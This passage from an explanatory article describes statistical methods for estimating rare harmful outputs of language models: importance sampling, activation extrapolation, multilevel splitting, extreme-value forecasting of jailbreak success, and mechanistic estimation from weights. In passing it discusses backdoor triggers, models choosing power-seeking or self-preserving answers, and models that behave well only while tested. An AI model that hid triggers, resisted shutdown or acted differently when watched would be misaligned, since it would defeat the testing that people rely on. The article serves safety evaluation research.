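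Wu and Hilton used gradients to find inputs that make the target token more likely. Adjusting each input position independently worked better in the smaller models, while moving through whole inputs step by step worked better in the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute the result in larger models to more complex interactions between tokens.

Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the output. These models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which can form about 10<sup>42</sup> nine-token strings, so a search for a nine-token trigger needs signs that it is getting closer. If a model reacted only to the complete phrase, the search would almost certainly miss it and the estimate would be zero.

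Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. The better of the two versions Wu and Hilton tried records the activations just before the final prediction and splits each into a, the part along one chosen direction, and b, the rest. It then combines every a with every b, so n inputs yield n<sup>2</sup> activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to estimate a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>.

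In these tests, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were better than random sampling. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the reference values, partly because many of the estimates were zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those values in practice. On the same models, they found that importance sampling without the adjustment often gives zero for the rarest tokens.

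### Heavy tails and dependent activations

Extrapolation gives an estimate even for very rare outputs, but the estimate may be wrong. The method chooses the two parts, a and b, to be uncorrelated, but pairing any value of a with any value of b is valid only if they are independent. Suppose an output occurs only when both parts are extremely large, and each is that large on one input in 1,000. If they are independent, the output has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>. If the same inputs make both parts large, the probability is 10<sup>−3</sup>, and if different inputs do, it is zero. The overall correlation could be zero in all three cases, because the other inputs can offset the contribution of these few.

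Heavy tails make the problem worse. A Gaussian quantity is more than five standard deviations above its mean about three times in ten million. A quantity that follows a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the middle but has heavier tails, is that far above its mean about seven times in 10,000. Assuming a Gaussian in the second case would underestimate the probability by a factor of more than 2,000.

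The estimates can therefore be too high or too low. In the small transformers, Parulekar and Liu found that the estimates from recombined activations were mostly too high, especially for the rarest outputs. They attribute this to outliers and to dependence that remains between the two parts after the correlation is removed.

A different method, based on adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the samples that reach each of nine successive stages pass it, the probability of passing all nine is 10<sup>−9</sup>. A few thousand samples at each stage are enough to estimate each fraction, whereas a few thousand direct samples would almost certainly miss the final event.

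Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations instead of texts. They start with typical activations and give each a higher score the closer the target token is to overtaking the most likely other token. They discard the lowest-scoring activations, copy the rest and move the copies slightly at random, rejecting any move that takes the score below the current limit. They then raise the limit and repeat until the target token is ahead. They multiply the fractions that survive each stage to get the estimate.

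The random moves have to keep the activations realistic, so the method needs a statistical model of normal activations. In tuning tests, a Gaussian model gave a median loss about five times that of a Student t model. The Student t model still treats the coordinates as independent after removing their correlations, so it misses any dependence that remains. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

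On average, their estimates were closer to the true probabilities than those from recombining activations, but they varied more from one token to the next. Across the methods, this variation ranged from about 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, so some estimates were off by a factor of a thousand. The better method depends on which kind of error matters more. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did better in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

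Even the reference values are uncertain, because at a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, 4.3 billion random inputs produce the target token only about four times, giving a relative error of 48 percent. The activations found by multilevel splitting also may not correspond to any possible text. Both studies concern single tokens after random strings, in models with at most four layers, so they don't show how well these methods would work for a harmful plan that a large model carries out over many steps.

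### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A developer can also learn something from queries that have not yet caused a failure. Because of the randomness in how chatbots choose tokens, a query that a model refuses 999 times may still get a harmful answer the next time. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a single response shows the unwanted behavior the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the chance that at least one response shows the behavior is

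1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

For a million queries that each have a probability of one in a million, this is 63 percent, though no single query looks dangerous.

Usually, however, a few queries carry much of the risk. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how high the worst elicitation probability will be among many more queries. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, their forecast has the form

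−ln Q(n) = C / n<sup>k</sup>

where C and k come from a straight-line fit to the ten highest values in the test, after taking logarithms. Suppose the test gives Q(100) = e<sup>−16</sup>, about one in nine million, and Q(1,000) = e<sup>−8</sup>, about one in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is e<sup>−4</sup>, or 1.8 percent, and for 100,000 it is e<sup>−2</sup>, or 14 percent. A test in which nothing went wrong can thus warn of a query that will often succeed.

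Tests of this method on Claude models from 2024 used automatically generated requests for information about dangerous substances. To keep the tests practical, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than using only the highest.

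They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which are the cases where a developer would most need the forecast.

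A fit to ten values depends heavily on which queries are in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same distribution. This matters for triggers because if no test query contains the Latin phrase, the ten highest values contain no information about it, and the fitted line will miss the jump to 98.9 percent.

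### Estimating from weights instead of samples

The methods described so far all rely on running the model on some inputs and assuming something about the rest. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a more ambitious aim, which is to use a model's weights to calculate how often it fails. A developer could then train the model to lower the calculated probability of a catastrophe, even if nobody has seen an input that causes one. Training against an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause failures.

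Suppose a response is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and researchers find by analyzing the network that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−18</sup>. Seeing one by random sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples, while the Alignment Research Center calculates that estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples.

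That figure is optimistic. A million samples per condition would yield an average of one success per condition. About three-quarters of the time, at least one condition would have no successes, making the whole estimate zero. With 100 million samples per condition, the final estimate would typically be within about 17 percent of the true value. That many samples is still a tiny fraction of 10<sup>18</sup>, so the argument still holds.

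The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose a trigger that appears in one input in a billion makes all three conditions true. Each condition's probability rises by only a tenth of a percent of its value, which these samples couldn't detect. But the probability of a catastrophe becomes 10<sup>−9</sup>, a billion times the estimate. The estimator therefore has to find such shared causes in the network instead of assuming there are none.

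The Alignment Research Center conjectures a "matching sampling principle": for any type of network, there is an estimator that can estimate the average output from the weights and a short explanation of their structure. Given the computing time needed to run the network on N random inputs, its squared error should be no larger than that of averaging the N outputs. The explanation can't just contain the answer, because the estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

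The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the organization hasn't defined formally. Roughly, it means that the estimator may never extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without a further explanation for these outputs, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, since only 100 of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs have been tested. This makes sense for a model that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

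The principle requires only that estimates be as good as sampling's, because some networks have no structure to exploit. The hope is that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

So far the best evidence comes from wide random networks, where Wu and colleagues calculate average outputs without running any inputs. They tested their method on rare events using networks with a width of 256 and a final step that outputs 1 only if its input is above 3. With the same amount of computation, random sampling could use about 5,700 inputs, so it does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Their method had a relative error under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it still beat the alternatives they tried until the probabilities fell to around two in 100 million.

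Trained networks remain the main obstacle. In a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the organization doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case in which an estimator uses learned structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

A model's structure may also be hard to find in its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If someone could scramble a model's weights this way, analyzing them afterwards could be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms, and hopes this will take no more compute than the training itself. But a company that downloads a finished model, or receives one from a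 supplier it doesn't trust, may have no such record.

An estimator also needs a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, and a capable model might learn to produce catastrophic outputs that the definition misses. It needs a description of the inputs as well. The Alignment Research Center is willing to learn this description from samples because, although training may have selected a model's weights to look good, nothing has selected ordinary data to deceive anyone. This reason doesn't apply when an attacker selects inputs to cause failures.

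Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. With the 48,262-token vocabulary of their small models, a random string would match a nine-token trigger with a probability of about 10<sup>−42</sup>, so the estimator would have to distinguish 10<sup>−42</sup> from zero. No amount of sampling could do that, but multiplying the probabilities of the nine separate tokens could, though only if the estimator had found the structure in the weights that connects those tokens to the output.
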